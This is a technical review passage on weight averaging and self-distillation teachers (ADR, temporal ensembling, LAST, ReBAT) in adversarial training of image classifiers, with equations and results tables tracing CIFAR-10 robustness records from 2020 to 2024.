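The simplest way to get such a teacher is to keep an EMA of the weights, $\theta'$, and run the training images through it. This practice comes from semi-supervised learning, where people call the averaged network a "mean teacher". The alternative is to average past predictions. The run keeps a list of class probabilities $\bar p_i$ for each training image $x_i$ and updates it once per epoch:

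$$\bar p_i \leftarrow \rho\,\bar p_i + (1-\rho)\,f_\theta(x_i)$$

Here $f_\theta(x_i)$ stands for the running model's predicted probabilities, and $\rho$ is the fraction of the old average that survives.

When snapshots are close together, a network with averaged weights gives nearly the same outputs as the average of the snapshots' predictions, so the two teachers can produce similar labels. However, only the network with averaged weights can label any image, including a perturbed one, because averaged predictions are stored only for the training images. Storing them takes about 2 megabytes for CIFAR-10, which needs 500,000 numbers, and would take about 5 gigabytes for ImageNet, which has about 1.3 million images and 1,000 classes. The window of a prediction average is also measured in epochs rather than steps, so $\rho = 0.9$ means about ten epochs at any batch size.

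Averaged weights are usually more robust than the running model even without distillation, so a fair test has to measure how much the averaged model's soft labels add to the gain from averaging alone.

### How ADR makes a label

Wu, Wang and Chen (2023), in *Annealing Self-Distillation Rectification Improves Adversarial Training*, use an EMA of the weights as the teacher. Their method, ADR, begins with the averaged model's logits $z_{\theta'}(x)$ for the clean image and softens them with a temperature:

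$$q = \mathrm{softmax}\big(z_{\theta'}(x)/T\big)$$

It then mixes $q$ with the hard label $y$. If $q_y$ is the probability of the correct class and $q_{\max}$ the highest probability of any class, the target $p$ is

$$p = \lambda_x\,q + (1-\lambda_x)\,y,\qquad \lambda_x=\mathrm{clip}_{[0,1]}\big(\lambda-(q_{\max}-q_y)\big)$$

If the teacher is right, $q_{\max}=q_y$ and the mixing weight is simply $\lambda$. If it is wrong, the hard label gets more weight, by exactly the amount by which the wrong class leads. One training step looks like this:

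```
for each batch (x, y):
    set T and λ from their schedules
    q ← soft labels of θ' for the clean images x, at temperature T
    p ← mixture of q and y, with the correction for wrong teachers
    δ ← PGD-10 attack on θ that raises the loss against p
    θ ← SGD update of θ on (x + δ), with target p
    θ' ← τ·θ' + (1 − τ)·θ
```

The attack and the weight update both use $p$, so the label must be computed before the perturbation. Wu and colleagues justify labelling the clean image by showing that a robust network's predictions change little under attack. Because the label comes from the clean image, it cannot reflect how a particular perturbation changed that image. Distillation with a fixed teacher usually labels the perturbed image instead.

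Both $T$ and $\lambda$ follow a cosine schedule. On CIFAR-10, $T$ falls from 2.5 to 2 while $\lambda$ rises from 0.7 to 0.95. An untrained teacher provides little useful information, so the schedules make its early labels softer and give them less weight.

### An invented example with three classes

Suppose the image shows a cat and training is almost over, so $T=2$ and $\lambda=0.95$. The logits here are invented. A correct teacher gives 4 for cat, 2 for dog and 0 for truck, while a wrong teacher gives 2 for cat and 4 for dog.

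| Label | Cat | Dog | Truck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct teacher, soft label $q$ | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 |
| Correct teacher, target $p$ | 0.682 | 0.232 | 0.086 |
| Wrong teacher, soft label $q$ | 0.245 | 0.665 | 0.090 |
| Wrong teacher, target without correction | 0.282 | 0.632 | 0.086 |
| Wrong teacher, target $p$ | 0.600 | 0.352 | 0.048 |

The teacher misclassifies the cat image, giving dog a probability 0.420 higher than cat, so the weight on its prediction falls from 0.95 to 0.53 and the hard label receives the other 0.47. The resulting target gives cat a higher probability than dog but still reflects this cat's resemblance to a dog.

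The correction always keeps the correct class ahead. If the wrong class leads by $g$ and $\lambda_x$ is above zero, the correct class leads in the final target by

$$(1-\lambda)(1+g)+g^2$$

which is positive for any $\lambda$ below 1. If $g$ is as large as $\lambda$, the target is just the hard label. Without the correction, the wrong class would win whenever $g$ exceeded $(1-\lambda)/\lambda$. That threshold is 0.43 at the start of the schedule but only 0.05 at the end, so the correction matters most late in training.

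The two schedules largely offset each other. With the settings from the start of training, the correct teacher's logits would give the cat class a target of 0.724 instead of 0.682. The labels therefore change during training mainly because the teacher changes.

Dong, Liu and Shang drew the opposite conclusion about the teacher's mistakes. Their tuned labels let a wrong class keep the highest probability, so the student did not have to fit images that the teacher could not learn. ADR gives those images nearly hard labels if the teacher is confidently wrong, which could encourage memorisation. The difference may affect few images, because ADR's teacher is given clean images and classifies many more of them correctly than adversarial ones.

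### Results with the EMA teacher

The table shows AutoAttack results for a ResNet-18 with its current weights rather than averaged ones, so any gain comes from the labels.

| Training | Robust, best | Robust, last | Clean, at best robust checkpoint | Clean, last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, hard labels | 48.81% | 43.19% | 82.52% | 83.77% |
| CIFAR-10, ADR | 50.38% | 47.18% | 82.41% | 85.08% |
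| CIFAR-10, TRADES | 50.10% | 48.17% | 82.95% | 82.42% |
| CIFAR-10, TRADES and ADR | 51.02% | 50.40% | 83.40% | 83.76% |
| CIFAR-100, hard labels | 24.95% | 19.66% | 55.81% | 56.58% |
| CIFAR-100, ADR | 26.87% | 24.23% | 56.10% | 56.95% |
| TinyImageNet, hard labels | 18.06% | 15.86% | 45.87% | 49.35% |
| TinyImageNet, ADR | 19.46% | 18.83% | 48.19% | 47.65% |

On CIFAR-10, ADR raises peak robust accuracy by 1.57 points and reduces the later decline from 5.62 to 3.20 points. Clean accuracy at the best checkpoint hardly changes. Mean accuracy against 100-step PGD over five runs rose from 52.60% to 54.91%, with standard deviations below 0.2 points, so random variation between runs does not explain the improvement.

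The gain at the peak is about the same as the 1.70 points that Dong, Liu and Shang got from a fixed teacher with tuned settings, and it takes far less computation. An epoch took 83 seconds instead of 81 with a ResNet-18, and 610 seconds instead of 575 with a WRN-34-10, where adversarial weight perturbation (AWP) took 650.

On CIFAR-100, ADR alone scored 26.87%, practically level with the best of the other distillation methods at 26.70%. Wu and colleagues also claim a clear lead over those methods, but they base it on the 28.50% that ADR scored when combined with weight averaging and AWP.

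### Teachers that remember predictions

Dong, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training*, average predictions instead of weights, a technique called temporal ensembling. They keep the hard label in full and add a penalty for departing from the image's past predictions:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\Big[\mathrm{CE}\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta),y_i\big)+w\,\big\|f_\theta(x_i+\delta)-\hat p_i\big\|_2^2\Big]$$

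Here $\hat p_i$ is the average $\bar p_i$ of clean-image predictions, rescaled so that its entries add up to 1. The weight $w$ rises gradually to 30, and $\rho$ is 0.9. *Boundary Adversarial Examples Against Adversarial Overfitting* (2022) describes the penalty as taking effect close to the first learning-rate drop. By then the network has fitted the easy images but still has low confidence on the difficult ones, and the penalty discourages higher confidence on those.

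This kind of distillation works only if the network's past uncertainty reflects something about the image. Dong, Xu and colleagues tested this by training two networks from different random seeds and ranking the training images by their loss under attack. The rankings agreed closely, with a Kendall correlation of 0.85, where 1 means an identical order. Difficulty is therefore mostly a property of the image, at least for networks trained in the same way.

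On CIFAR-10, temporal ensembling raised a ResNet-18's accuracy against AutoAttack from 47.74% to 50.59% at the best checkpoint and from 41.84% to 49.62% at the last. Clean accuracy at the best checkpoint fell from 83.75% to 82.35%. Robust accuracy improved more on SVHN, from 46.61% to 51.44% at the best checkpoint and from 38.24% to 50.61% at the last. Label smoothing reached only 49.02% at the best checkpoint and 44.39% at the last on CIFAR-10, so training on past predictions helped more than softening the labels uniformly.

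Temporal ensembling has a much less clear advantage over Chen and colleagues' method, which combines two fixed teachers with SWA. Against PGD-10, temporal ensembling was 0.90 points ahead at the best checkpoint. Against AutoAttack, it was 0.17 points ahead at the best checkpoint and 0.21 points behind at the end of training. Its clean accuracy was about 2.5 points lower, but it avoids the two extra training runs needed for the fixed teachers.

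In 2024, Li, Yu and colleagues, in *Soften to Defend*, changed two things about this scheme. They average a mixture of the predictions for the clean and the perturbed image, and they put the result into the target itself:

$$p_i=r\,\bar p_i+(1-r)\,y_i$$

A ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with Self-Guided Label Refinement scored 51.2% against AutoAttack at the best checkpoint and 50.2% at the last, with clean accuracies of 82.9% and 83.0%.

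They report that temporal ensembling does 0.6 points worse at both checkpoints, but their figures for it match, after rounding, the ones that Dong, Xu and colleagues had already published. Some of those are PGD-10 results that they list under PGD-20. The comparison is therefore probably between results from two laboratories, and a difference of 0.6 points is too small to show which method is better.

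Their search over settings gave noisy results. With $r=0$ the target is the hard label, so the temperature should have no effect, yet robust accuracy was 43.7%, 45.7% and 45.8% at three temperatures. Differences of a point or two elsewhere in that search therefore mean little. Changing $r$ had a larger effect. Robust accuracy was highest at $r=0.2$, between 53.9% and 55.9%, and fell to around 48% to 50% at $r=0.8$, where clean accuracy was also poor. ADR gives its teacher a far higher weight without this drop in accuracy. Its correction for wrong labels and its gradual schedule may be the reason, but nobody has tested them in the other method.

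### A proxy that is one step old

Liu, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Learn from the Past*, also use the network's history, but they average neither weights nor predictions. Their method, LAST, keeps the weights from one step earlier as a "proxy". The attack targets the current weights $\theta_t$. The gradient $g$ comes from running the attacked images through the previous weights $\theta_{t-1}$. They argue that the older weights make a better starting point for the defence because the attack did not have access to them. With learning rate $\eta$ and a coefficient $c$, the update is

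$$\theta_{t+1}=(1-c)\,\theta_t+c\,\big(\theta_{t-1}-\eta g\big)$$

Liu, Gao and colleagues compare this to momentum, in which an optimiser continues partly in the direction of its last step. Subtracting $\theta_t$ from both sides shows that the sign is reversed:

$$\theta_{t+1}-\theta_t=-c\,(\theta_t-\theta_{t-1})-c\,\eta g$$

At their setting of $c=0.8$, each step undoes 80% of the previous one. If the gradient stayed constant, the steps would settle at $c/(1+c)$, or 44%, of their normal size. Their optimiser also uses ordinary momentum, which complicates the effect, but a smaller effective learning rate could explain part of the smoother training they report. A control run with a lower learning rate would show how much.

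Most of the paper's results use this update without distillation. For a PreActResNet-18 trained with PGD-10, accuracy against AutoAttack rose from 47.09% to 47.71% on CIFAR-10, a gain about the size of the variation between runs. On CIFAR-100 it rose from 21.11% to 23.11%, which is below the roughly 24.8% that other laboratories get from the same network with hard labels. The advertised improvements of 9.2% and 20.3% are relative gains, equal to 1.2 and 1.4 percentage points, and come from tests at twice the usual perturbation limit.

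The self-distillation in LAST is a separate loss term that makes the proxy's prediction for the perturbed image resemble its own prediction for the clean one, much like the second term of TRADES. Liu, Gao and colleagues use it only in single-step training at 16/255, where robust accuracy would otherwise collapse to zero. In their training curves, the proxy update slows the collapse and adding the self-distillation term prevents it. These results concern catastrophic overfitting and provide little evidence about whether a past version of a network can prevent robust overfitting.

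### Can an overfitting student teach itself?

If the student memorises its training images after a learning-rate drop, the average of its weights will soon memorise them too. Lee and Chung found that an overfitted teacher worsens the late decline in robustness, so a teacher made from this average might start to harm the student just when distillation is needed.

ADR's protection cannot come from keeping old weights in the teacher for a long time. Wu and colleagues use a decay rate of 0.995 with batches of 128, which gives an averaging window of half an epoch. Weights from before a learning-rate drop make up 14% of the teacher one epoch after the drop and 2% after two epochs. The prediction averages retain old values for longer, but the share from before the drop still falls to about 0.5% after 50 epochs.

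A better reply is that the feedback works in both directions. Soft labels give the student less reason to become confident, so its average stays uncertain and goes on producing soft labels. How long this lasts depends on the temperature. Suppose that there are two classes, that the student fits its target exactly, and that the teacher then catches up with the student. If $a$ is the probability of the correct class and $T=1$, the labels stop changing only when

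$$a=\lambda a+(1-\lambda)$$

and for any $\lambda$ below 1 the only solution is $a=1$, the hard label. The teacher slows the approach to hard labels but doesn't prevent it. With $T=2$ and $\lambda=0.95$, the labels instead settle at about 0.55, because the temperature softens the teacher's answer again every time round.

Real students do not fit attacked images exactly, and ADR's results do not show a clear benefit from the higher final temperature. The student lost 3.20 points after its peak on CIFAR-10, where $T$ ends at 2, and 2.64 points on CIFAR-100, where $T$ ends at 1. The data sets differ too much for this comparison to isolate the effect of temperature.

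There is some direct evidence that a network's own predictions can help it resist wrong labels. Li and colleagues replaced the labels of 40% of the CIFAR-10 training images with random ones. With hard labels, the network eventually fitted nearly all of them. With self-guided labels, its training accuracy stayed below the share of labels left untouched, and test accuracy kept rising. Random labels are an easier case than robust overfitting, though, because nothing in the image supports them and the network's early predictions will usually disagree with them.

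The objection still has some force. With a fixed teacher and tuned labels, the PreActResNet-18 of Dong, Liu and Shang lost only 0.25 points after its peak, compared with 5.93 for hard labels. On CIFAR-10, ADR left more than half of the decline. Temporal ensembling left only about one point, so inheritance is not equally serious in every method. Temporal ensembling's longer memory and strong penalty may both help. A weak teacher at the start of training seems to matter less. When Wu and colleagues started ADR from an adversarially trained network, the best checkpoint scored 50.11%, no better than the 50.38% from random weights.

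A more direct test would be to freeze the averaged teacher at the first learning-rate drop in one run and keep updating it in another. If the decline were smaller with the frozen teacher, the student's errors must be reaching the teacher through the updates.

### Slowing the student down

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Balance, Imbalance, and Rebalance*, accept that a plain average inherits the running model's overfitting. Their method, ReBAT, tries to improve both models together. It adds a term that pulls the running model towards the averaged model's prediction for the same perturbed image:

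$$\mathrm{CE}\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),y\big)+\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,f_{\theta'}(x+\delta)\big)$$

ReBAT also uses smaller learning-rate drops. Wang, Li and colleagues think of adversarial training as a contest between the attack and the optimiser. At a high learning rate, the network cannot fit the fine patterns that the attack exploits. A sudden drop lets it memorise these patterns on the training images. The patterns do not transfer to new images, so memorising them makes the network more vulnerable to later attacks.

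To test this, they collected attacked images that the network got wrong at epoch 60. When the learning rate stayed at 0.1, later versions of the network still got more than three quarters of them wrong. After the rate dropped, the network classified most of them correctly, although its robust accuracy on the test set was falling. Larger drops also caused more overfitting, and they saw none without a drop. But Stutz and colleagues found overfitting at constant rates of 0.05 and 0.01, so a constant rate probably has to be high to prevent it.

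Dividing the learning rate by 2 instead of 10 left the averaged model with only slight overfitting and a higher peak accuracy, even with the ordinary loss. The added loss term also helped both models when the researchers tried it separately. The next table gives accuracy against AutoAttack in their CIFAR-10 experiments.

| Training | PreActResNet-18, best | PreActResNet-18, last | WRN-34-10, best | WRN-34-10, last |
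|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard labels | 47.51% | 42.31% | 51.94% | 45.87% |
| EMA alone | 49.89% | 43.83% | 52.65% | 46.34% |
| Two fixed teachers and SWA | 49.82% | 49.37% | 53.59% | 53.55% |
| Temporal ensembling | 50.12% | 49.09% | 52.88% | 50.56% |
| AWP | 50.09% | 49.85% | 53.32% | 53.38% |
| ReBAT | 51.13% | 51.22% | 54.78% | 54.80% |

Temporal ensembling loses little after its peak on the small network but 2.32 points on the large one, where the fixed teachers and SWA lose almost nothing. ReBAT prevents the decline on both networks. At the best checkpoint, its clean accuracy is 1.64 points lower than that of the EMA alone on the small network and 2.41 points lower on the large one.

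These figures do not show how much of ReBAT's gain comes from the teacher, because the method also uses a milder learning rate schedule. The schedule requires less compute than the teacher, and a plain EMA with the same schedule would be the baseline for comparison.

### When the averaged model is the one tested

ADR already maintains an averaged model, so testing it instead of the model being trained requires no extra computation. Wu and colleagues tested the averaged model with and without ADR's labels, and with and without AWP. All figures below are for the best checkpoint against AutoAttack.

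| Training | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10, WRN-34-10 | CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | CIFAR-100, WRN-34-10 | TinyImageNet, ResNet-18 | TinyImageNet, WRN-34-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard labels | 48.81% | 52.12% | 24.95% | 28.45% | 18.06% | 20.76% |
| EMA | 49.93% | 53.97% | 26.27% | 30.22% | 19.30% | 22.77% |
| ADR, running model | 50.38% | 53.25% | 26.87% | 29.35% | 19.46% | 21.85% |
| ADR, averaged model | 50.85% | 54.10% | 27.51% | 30.46% | 20.23% | 23.01% |
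| EMA and AWP | 50.72% | 55.01% | 27.36% | 30.73% | 19.58% | 23.22% |
| EMA, AWP and ADR | 51.18% | 55.26% | 28.50% | 31.60% | 20.12% | 23.33% |

ADR's labels add 0.92 to 1.24 points to the averaged model for the ResNet-18, but only 0.13 to 0.24 for the WRN-34-10. Any one of the WRN-34-10 differences could easily be due to chance, although all three are positive. On this larger network, testing the averaged model helps more than training on its labels, since the EMA with hard labels beats ADR's running model on all three data sets. On the ResNet-18, the order is reversed.

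Wu and colleagues did not tune ADR for the larger network, so its labels might help more with better settings. The EMA baseline was not tuned much either, but this probably matters little, because Gowal and colleagues tried the same decay rate at the same batch size and came within 0.21 points of their best result.

Adding ADR's labels to the averaged model also lowered clean accuracy in five of the six settings, by 0.55 to 2.62 points. In the sixth, ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, clean accuracy rose by 4.76 points.

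On all three data sets, AWP improves the averaged WRN-34-10 more than ADR does, while ADR improves the averaged ResNet-18 more. Adding ADR's labels to AWP raises robust accuracy by a further 0.11 to 1.14 points for both networks on every data set. TRADES already trains the network on its own soft predictions, so ADR's labels can be redundant with it. On CIFAR-10, they add 0.18 points to a ResNet-18 with an EMA, but lower its robust accuracy by 0.66 points when AWP is also used. On CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, which have many more classes, they add 1.09 to 1.82 points to the averaged TRADES models.

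A good teacher can also improve robustness at the end of training, which these comparisons don't show because they all use early stopping. By then, an EMA alone is only slightly more robust than the overfitted running model, while better labels can add several points. CutMix can prevent much of the late decline in robustness without a teacher. Wang, Li and colleagues added ReBAT's loss and milder schedule to CutMix and an EMA on the WRN-34-10, which raised the best checkpoint from 55.11% to 55.75% and the last from 53.60% to 55.72%. On the PreActResNet-18, the same changes added about half a point to both checkpoints, and the difference grew with longer training. After 500 epochs, ReBAT with CutMix had risen from 50.22% to 51.32%, while the EMA with CutMix had gained only 0.11 points.

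## How weight averaging became standard in leading recipes

Between 2020 and 2024, five papers raised the best reported AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 53.74% to 73.71%, at a perturbation size of 8/255 and without outside images. All five use an EMA of the weights with nearly the same settings, but only the first two measured its effect. Most of the rise came from generated training images, larger networks and longer training.

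### The recipe of 2020

Gowal and colleagues built their final recipe from the changes that had helped individually. They combined the TRADES loss, EMA weight averaging, a WRN-70-16 network with 267 million weights, and SiLU, a smooth alternative to the ReLU activation function. The network reached 57.20% accuracy against AutoAttack when trained on CIFAR-10 alone and 65.88% with extra web images, up from previous bests of 53.74% and 59.53%.

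The larger network explains little of the first gain, since a WRN-34-20, the architecture of the previous best, reached 56.86% with the new recipe. Size mattered more with extra images. A WRN-28-10 trained with them reached 62.80%, so the larger network accounted for 3.08 points of the 6.35-point gain.

The separate experiments allow a rough estimate of how much averaging contributed. Plain adversarial training of a WRN-34-20 had given 52.91% in the same laboratory, and the full recipe gave 56.82% against the same combined attacks, 3.91 points more. On the smaller WRN-28-10, averaging alone had added 1.41 points, TRADES 1.11 and SiLU about 0.8. If the gains are similar on the larger network, averaging accounts for a little over a third of the improvement.

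Weight averaging accounts for a smaller share of the improvement when training uses extra images. The full recipe raised the WRN-28-10 from 58.41% to 62.76%, a gain of 4.35 points. Separately, SiLU added 1.13 points, TRADES 1.04, putting more web images in each batch 0.95, weight averaging 0.73, and better selection of web images 0.71. These separate gains add up to 4.56 points, close to the combined gain, and averaging supplies about a sixth of that total.

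### From web images to generated ones

The web images came from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection that its creators withdrew because it contained offensive pictures. The next papers tried to do without it. Rebuffi and colleagues first added CutMix. With weight averaging, a WRN-70-16 reached 60.07% using CutMix, compared with 57.17% using padding and cropping. Without averaging, CutMix was no better than padding and cropping on a smaller network, so the gain of 2.90 points probably comes from combining CutMix with averaging.

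They then generated new images with a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes the noise in many small steps until a picture remains. Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Robustness using Generated Data*, developed this idea further. The procedure has three stages:

1. Train a diffusion model and an ordinary, non-robust classifier on the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images.
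2. Generate a large set of images and let the classifier label them.
3. Train the robust network on batches that mix original and generated images.

For plain adversarial training, the objective becomes

$$\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),y\big)\Big]+(1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}_{\tilde x}\Big[\max_{\delta} L\big(f_\theta(\tilde x+\delta),c(\tilde x)\big)\Big]$$

where $\tilde x$ is a generated image, $c(\tilde x)$ the classifier's label for it, and $\alpha$ the share of original images, often 0.2 or 0.3. The actual recipes use the TRADES loss in place of $L$.

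To test whether a model trained on the same 50,000 images could supply anything new, Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues found the nearest neighbour of each generated image among the training images, the test images and the other generated images. About 29% of the diffusion model's images were closest to a training image, and about the same share were closest to a test image. With mixup, 90% were closest to a training image and 4% to a test image. The diffusion model therefore appears to fill in gaps between the training images, while mixup stays near them.

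Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues fitted a Gaussian distribution to each class and drew a million blurry images from the fitted distributions. Even these poor images raised the robust accuracy of a WRN-28-10 by 0.93 points, a gain the researchers compare to that from weight averaging. A million images from their diffusion model, DDPM, raised it by 6.29 points.

With a WRN-70-16, a million DDPM images gave 63.58% robust accuracy, and adding CutMix gave 64.20%. Training with 100 million images for 2,000 epochs raised it to 66.10%.

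### Better images and more computation

*Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2023) kept almost the same training pipeline but replaced DDPM with a newer diffusion model, EDM. With 50 million images, a WRN-70-16 reached 70.69% robust accuracy and 93.25% clean accuracy. The 66.10% run had used the same network, batch size, number of epochs and decay rate.

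Only part of the 4.59-point gain came from image quality. Wang, Pang and colleagues also used label smoothing of 0.1 and generated each image for a chosen class instead of labeling it afterwards with a classifier. In smaller experiments with a million images, label smoothing added 0.52 points and choosing the class in advance added 0.90. Reducing the diffusion model's steps per image from 20 to 5 lowered image quality, and robust accuracy fell from 63.35% to 57.78%.

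The recipe no longer included CutMix at this point. With a million EDM images, CutMix lowered the robust accuracy of a WRN-28-10 from 63.35% to 62.81%, and none of the other augmentations tested beat padding, cropping and flipping.

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, followed the settings of Wang, Pang and colleagues and asked how best to spend a given amount of computation. They trained eight sizes of Wide ResNet, from 6 to 316 million weights, on up to 100 million generated images, and fitted the loss under attack with a formula of the form

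$$L=\frac{A}{N^{a}}+\frac{B}{D^{b}}+E$$

Here $N$ is the number of weights, $D$ the number of training images, and $A$, $B$, $E$, $a$ and $b$ are fitted constants. $B$ and $E$ depend on the quality of the generated images. With good images, increasing computation raises the best network size and the best number of images at about the same rate.

By this measure, the previous record holder, a WRN-70-16, was too large for its training budget. With the same budget, a WRN-82-8 with 79 million weights, less than a third as many, reached 71.59% robust accuracy, almost a percentage point higher. With a larger budget, a WRN-94-16 reached 73.71% robust and 93.68% clean accuracy.

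### The same average throughout

The table lists the main recipes, all of which use TRADES and PGD-10. An epoch again means 50,000 training images of any kind, and "window" means the averaging window.

| Recipe | Network | Training images | Epochs | Batch size | Decay rate τ | Window | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gowal and colleagues, 2020 | WRN-70-16 | CIFAR-10 | 200 | 512 | 0.9975 | 4.1 epochs | 57.20% |
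| Gowal and colleagues, 2020 | WRN-70-16 | CIFAR-10 and web images | 400 | 1,024 | 0.995 | 4.1 epochs | 65.88% |
| Rebuffi and colleagues, 2021 | WRN-70-16 | CIFAR-10 with CutMix | 400 | 512 | 0.999 | 10.2 epochs | 60.07% |
| Rebuffi and colleagues, 2021 | WRN-70-16 | CIFAR-10 and 1M generated, with CutMix | 800 | 1,024 | 0.995 | 4.1 epochs | 64.20% |
| Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues, 2021 | WRN-70-16 | CIFAR-10 and 100M generated | 2,000 | 1,024 | 0.995 | 4.1 epochs | 66.10% |
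| Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2023 | WRN-70-16 | CIFAR-10 and 50M generated | 2,000 | 1,024 | 0.995 | 4.1 epochs | 70.69% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues, 2024 | WRN-94-16 | CIFAR-10 and 300M generated | 10,000 | 2,048 | 0.995 | 8.2 epochs | 73.71% |

The epochs and batch size in the second row are the study's standard settings for training with extra images. The 10,000 epochs in the last row correspond to 500 million training images.

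The later papers call the average SWA or cite Izmailov and colleagues for it, but all give a decay rate, so the average is still an EMA.

From the first row to the last, robust accuracy rose by 16.51 points. Weight averaging may contribute to each score, but it cannot explain much of the rise, because every run used an EMA and the averaging barely changed. Averaging was new only in the 2020 recipe.

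Training runs became ten or fifty times longer. A window of 4.1 epochs covers 2% of a 200-epoch run but only 0.2% of a 2,000-epoch run. In the last row, even the doubled window covers less than 0.1%. None of the papers in this series reports searching for a new decay rate for the longer runs.

### Why averaging stayed after overfitting disappeared

Weight averaging does more than reduce robust overfitting, since it remained useful even when generated images addressed that problem. Wang, Pang and colleagues trained a WRN-28-10 for 400 epochs with different numbers of generated images and compared the robust accuracy of the best and last checkpoints under AutoAttack.

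| Generated images | Best epoch | Robust, best | Robust, last |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91 | 54.37% | 45.29% |
| 100,000 | 274 | 58.85% | 53.42% |
| 200,000 | 365 | 59.91% | 59.11% |
| 500,000 | 395 | 62.76% | 62.77% |
| 1 million | 394 | 63.35% | 63.50% |
| 50 million | 395 | 64.53% | 64.51% |

Their recipe includes an EMA, yet the network in the first row still lost 9.08 points after its peak, which shows that a short average does little to prevent overfitting in a long training run. Training with half a million generated images eliminated the decline.

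This is probably because the network trains on each generated image too few times to memorise it. In the 70.69% run, 80% of each batch was generated, so 2,000 epochs drew 80 million samples from a set of 50 million generated images. On average, the network trained on each generated image 1.6 times, compared with 400 times for each original image.

Averaging can still help in such runs, as Rebuffi and colleagues found with extra web images. But their learning rate stayed at a tenth of its starting value for the last third of training, so the weights still moved enough for an average to differ from the latest snapshot.

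The later recipes lower the learning rate smoothly along a cosine curve, which normally ends near zero. If the curve spans a whole 2,000-epoch run, the rate at 4.1 epochs before the end is about

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\Big(1-\cos\frac{4.1\,\pi}{2000}\Big)\approx 0.00001$$

of its highest value. The running model hardly moves during the last averaging window, so the averaged model at the end must be almost the same network. The best checkpoints in these runs also come close to the end. In a 2,000-epoch run with 20 million generated images, Wang, Pang and colleagues found the best one at epoch 1,978, when the learning rate on the same curve would be about 0.03% of its peak.

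This suggests that averaging contributes very little to the final weights of the largest recipes, perhaps much less than the 0.73 points measured in 2020 with a schedule that fell in steps. Averaging may still make the model more robust in the middle of training, but that model isn't the one used. The calculation is inconclusive because the learning rate in the exact schedules may end above zero. Attacking both the averaged and unaveraged weights would test this directly, with no extra training, since each run ends with both.

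None of the three later papers reports that comparison. Wang, Pang and colleagues varied the batch size, label smoothing and the TRADES weight $\beta$, but not the weight averaging. Their batch-size test may have changed the averaging indirectly. With 5 million generated images, robust accuracy rose from 63.90% at a batch size of 128 to 65.50% at 2,048. If the decay rate stayed at 0.995, the averaging window grew from half an epoch to 8.2 epochs. Larger batches also mean fewer and less noisy updates, so either change could explain the 1.60-point gain.

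Groups probably kept using weight averaging for simpler reasons. Wang, Pang and colleagues started from a public implementation of Rebuffi and colleagues' recipe, and Bartoldson and colleagues adopted Wang, Pang and colleagues' settings. Averaging takes little extra compute, and nobody had found that it did harm at this decay rate. Other ways to get small gains at this level take a lot of compute. With 20 million generated images, extending a WRN-28-10's training from 1,600 to 2,400 epochs added only 0.17 points. A group that wants a record therefore has little reason to remove averaging to see whether it still helps.

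### How far the standings go

RobustBench is a public leaderboard that ranks defences by their accuracy against AutoAttack. Its best CIFAR-10 entries at 8/255 had reached 66.11% without outside images and 66.58% with them before Wang, Pang and colleagues reached 70.69%. Changes to the Wide ResNet architecture then raised this to 71.07%. Bartoldson and colleagues set a record of 73.71% in 2024, which may have been beaten since.

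A score of 100% is not a sensible target for this test. Bartoldson and colleagues had three members of their team and GPT-4 review the 2,629 attacked images that their best network got wrong. They judged 727 invalid because the attack had made the original object unrecognisable or made it look like another class. Leaving those images out raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%.

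They estimate that people would get about 90% of all attacked images right, assuming they make no mistakes on the images the network classified correctly. The fitted formula levels off at about the same accuracy. This agreement is encouraging, but three participants who know the research are a small and unusual sample. They also estimate that reaching this accuracy by scale alone would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, compared with somewhat more than $10^{21}$ for the record network. They conclude that further progress needs more efficient training methods. Weight averaging was attractive in 2020 because it was efficient, but every training run behind the estimate already used it.

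### Other data sets and ImageNet

The EMA spread to other small-image data sets along with the rest of the recipe. Gowal and colleagues kept their CIFAR-10 settings for CIFAR-100 and reached 30.03% without extra data. Wang, Pang and colleagues reached 42.67% on CIFAR-100 with 50 million generated images. They used the same decay rate for SVHN and TinyImageNet, where their best results were 64.01% and 31.30%. These scores again don't isolate the effect of weight averaging from the rest of each recipe.

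This series provides little evidence about weight averaging on ImageNet. Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues trained a ResNet-152 with a perturbation limit of 4/255 and raised its robust accuracy from 44.44% to 45.30% by adding 5 million generated images. Their general setup includes an EMA, but the comparison varies only the images. The gain was much smaller than on CIFAR-10, possibly because 5 million images are only about four times the size of ImageNet's training set, while a million are twenty times the size of CIFAR-10's.

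We therefore can't infer from the CIFAR-10 records that averaging is equally standard or equally useful on ImageNet, where researchers often train networks for fewer epochs and use different architectures. Bartoldson and colleagues likewise warn that their findings on scale need testing on other data sets and networks, such as vision transformers on ImageNet.

### Self-distillation is not a default

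None of the recipes in the table lists self-distillation among its settings. They use similar techniques, such as TRADES and label smoothing, and in the 2021 recipes another network labels the generated images. But that network is an ordinary classifier, and it labels unlabeled images rather than adding soft labels to labeled ones. None of the recipes uses an earlier or averaged copy of the robust network as the teacher.

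The extra compute is enough to explain the absence of a fixed teacher. A full-length teacher run for the record network would take at least another $10^{21}$ operations. With a larger compute budget, Bartoldson and colleagues could get a visible gain by adding parameters and images, and they could roughly predict its size with their formula. No comparable estimate exists for self-distillation at that scale.

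The leading recipes already keep an averaged model, and using one as the teacher in ADR lengthened training by only 2% to 6%. The extra computation therefore does not explain why these recipes don't use an averaged teacher.

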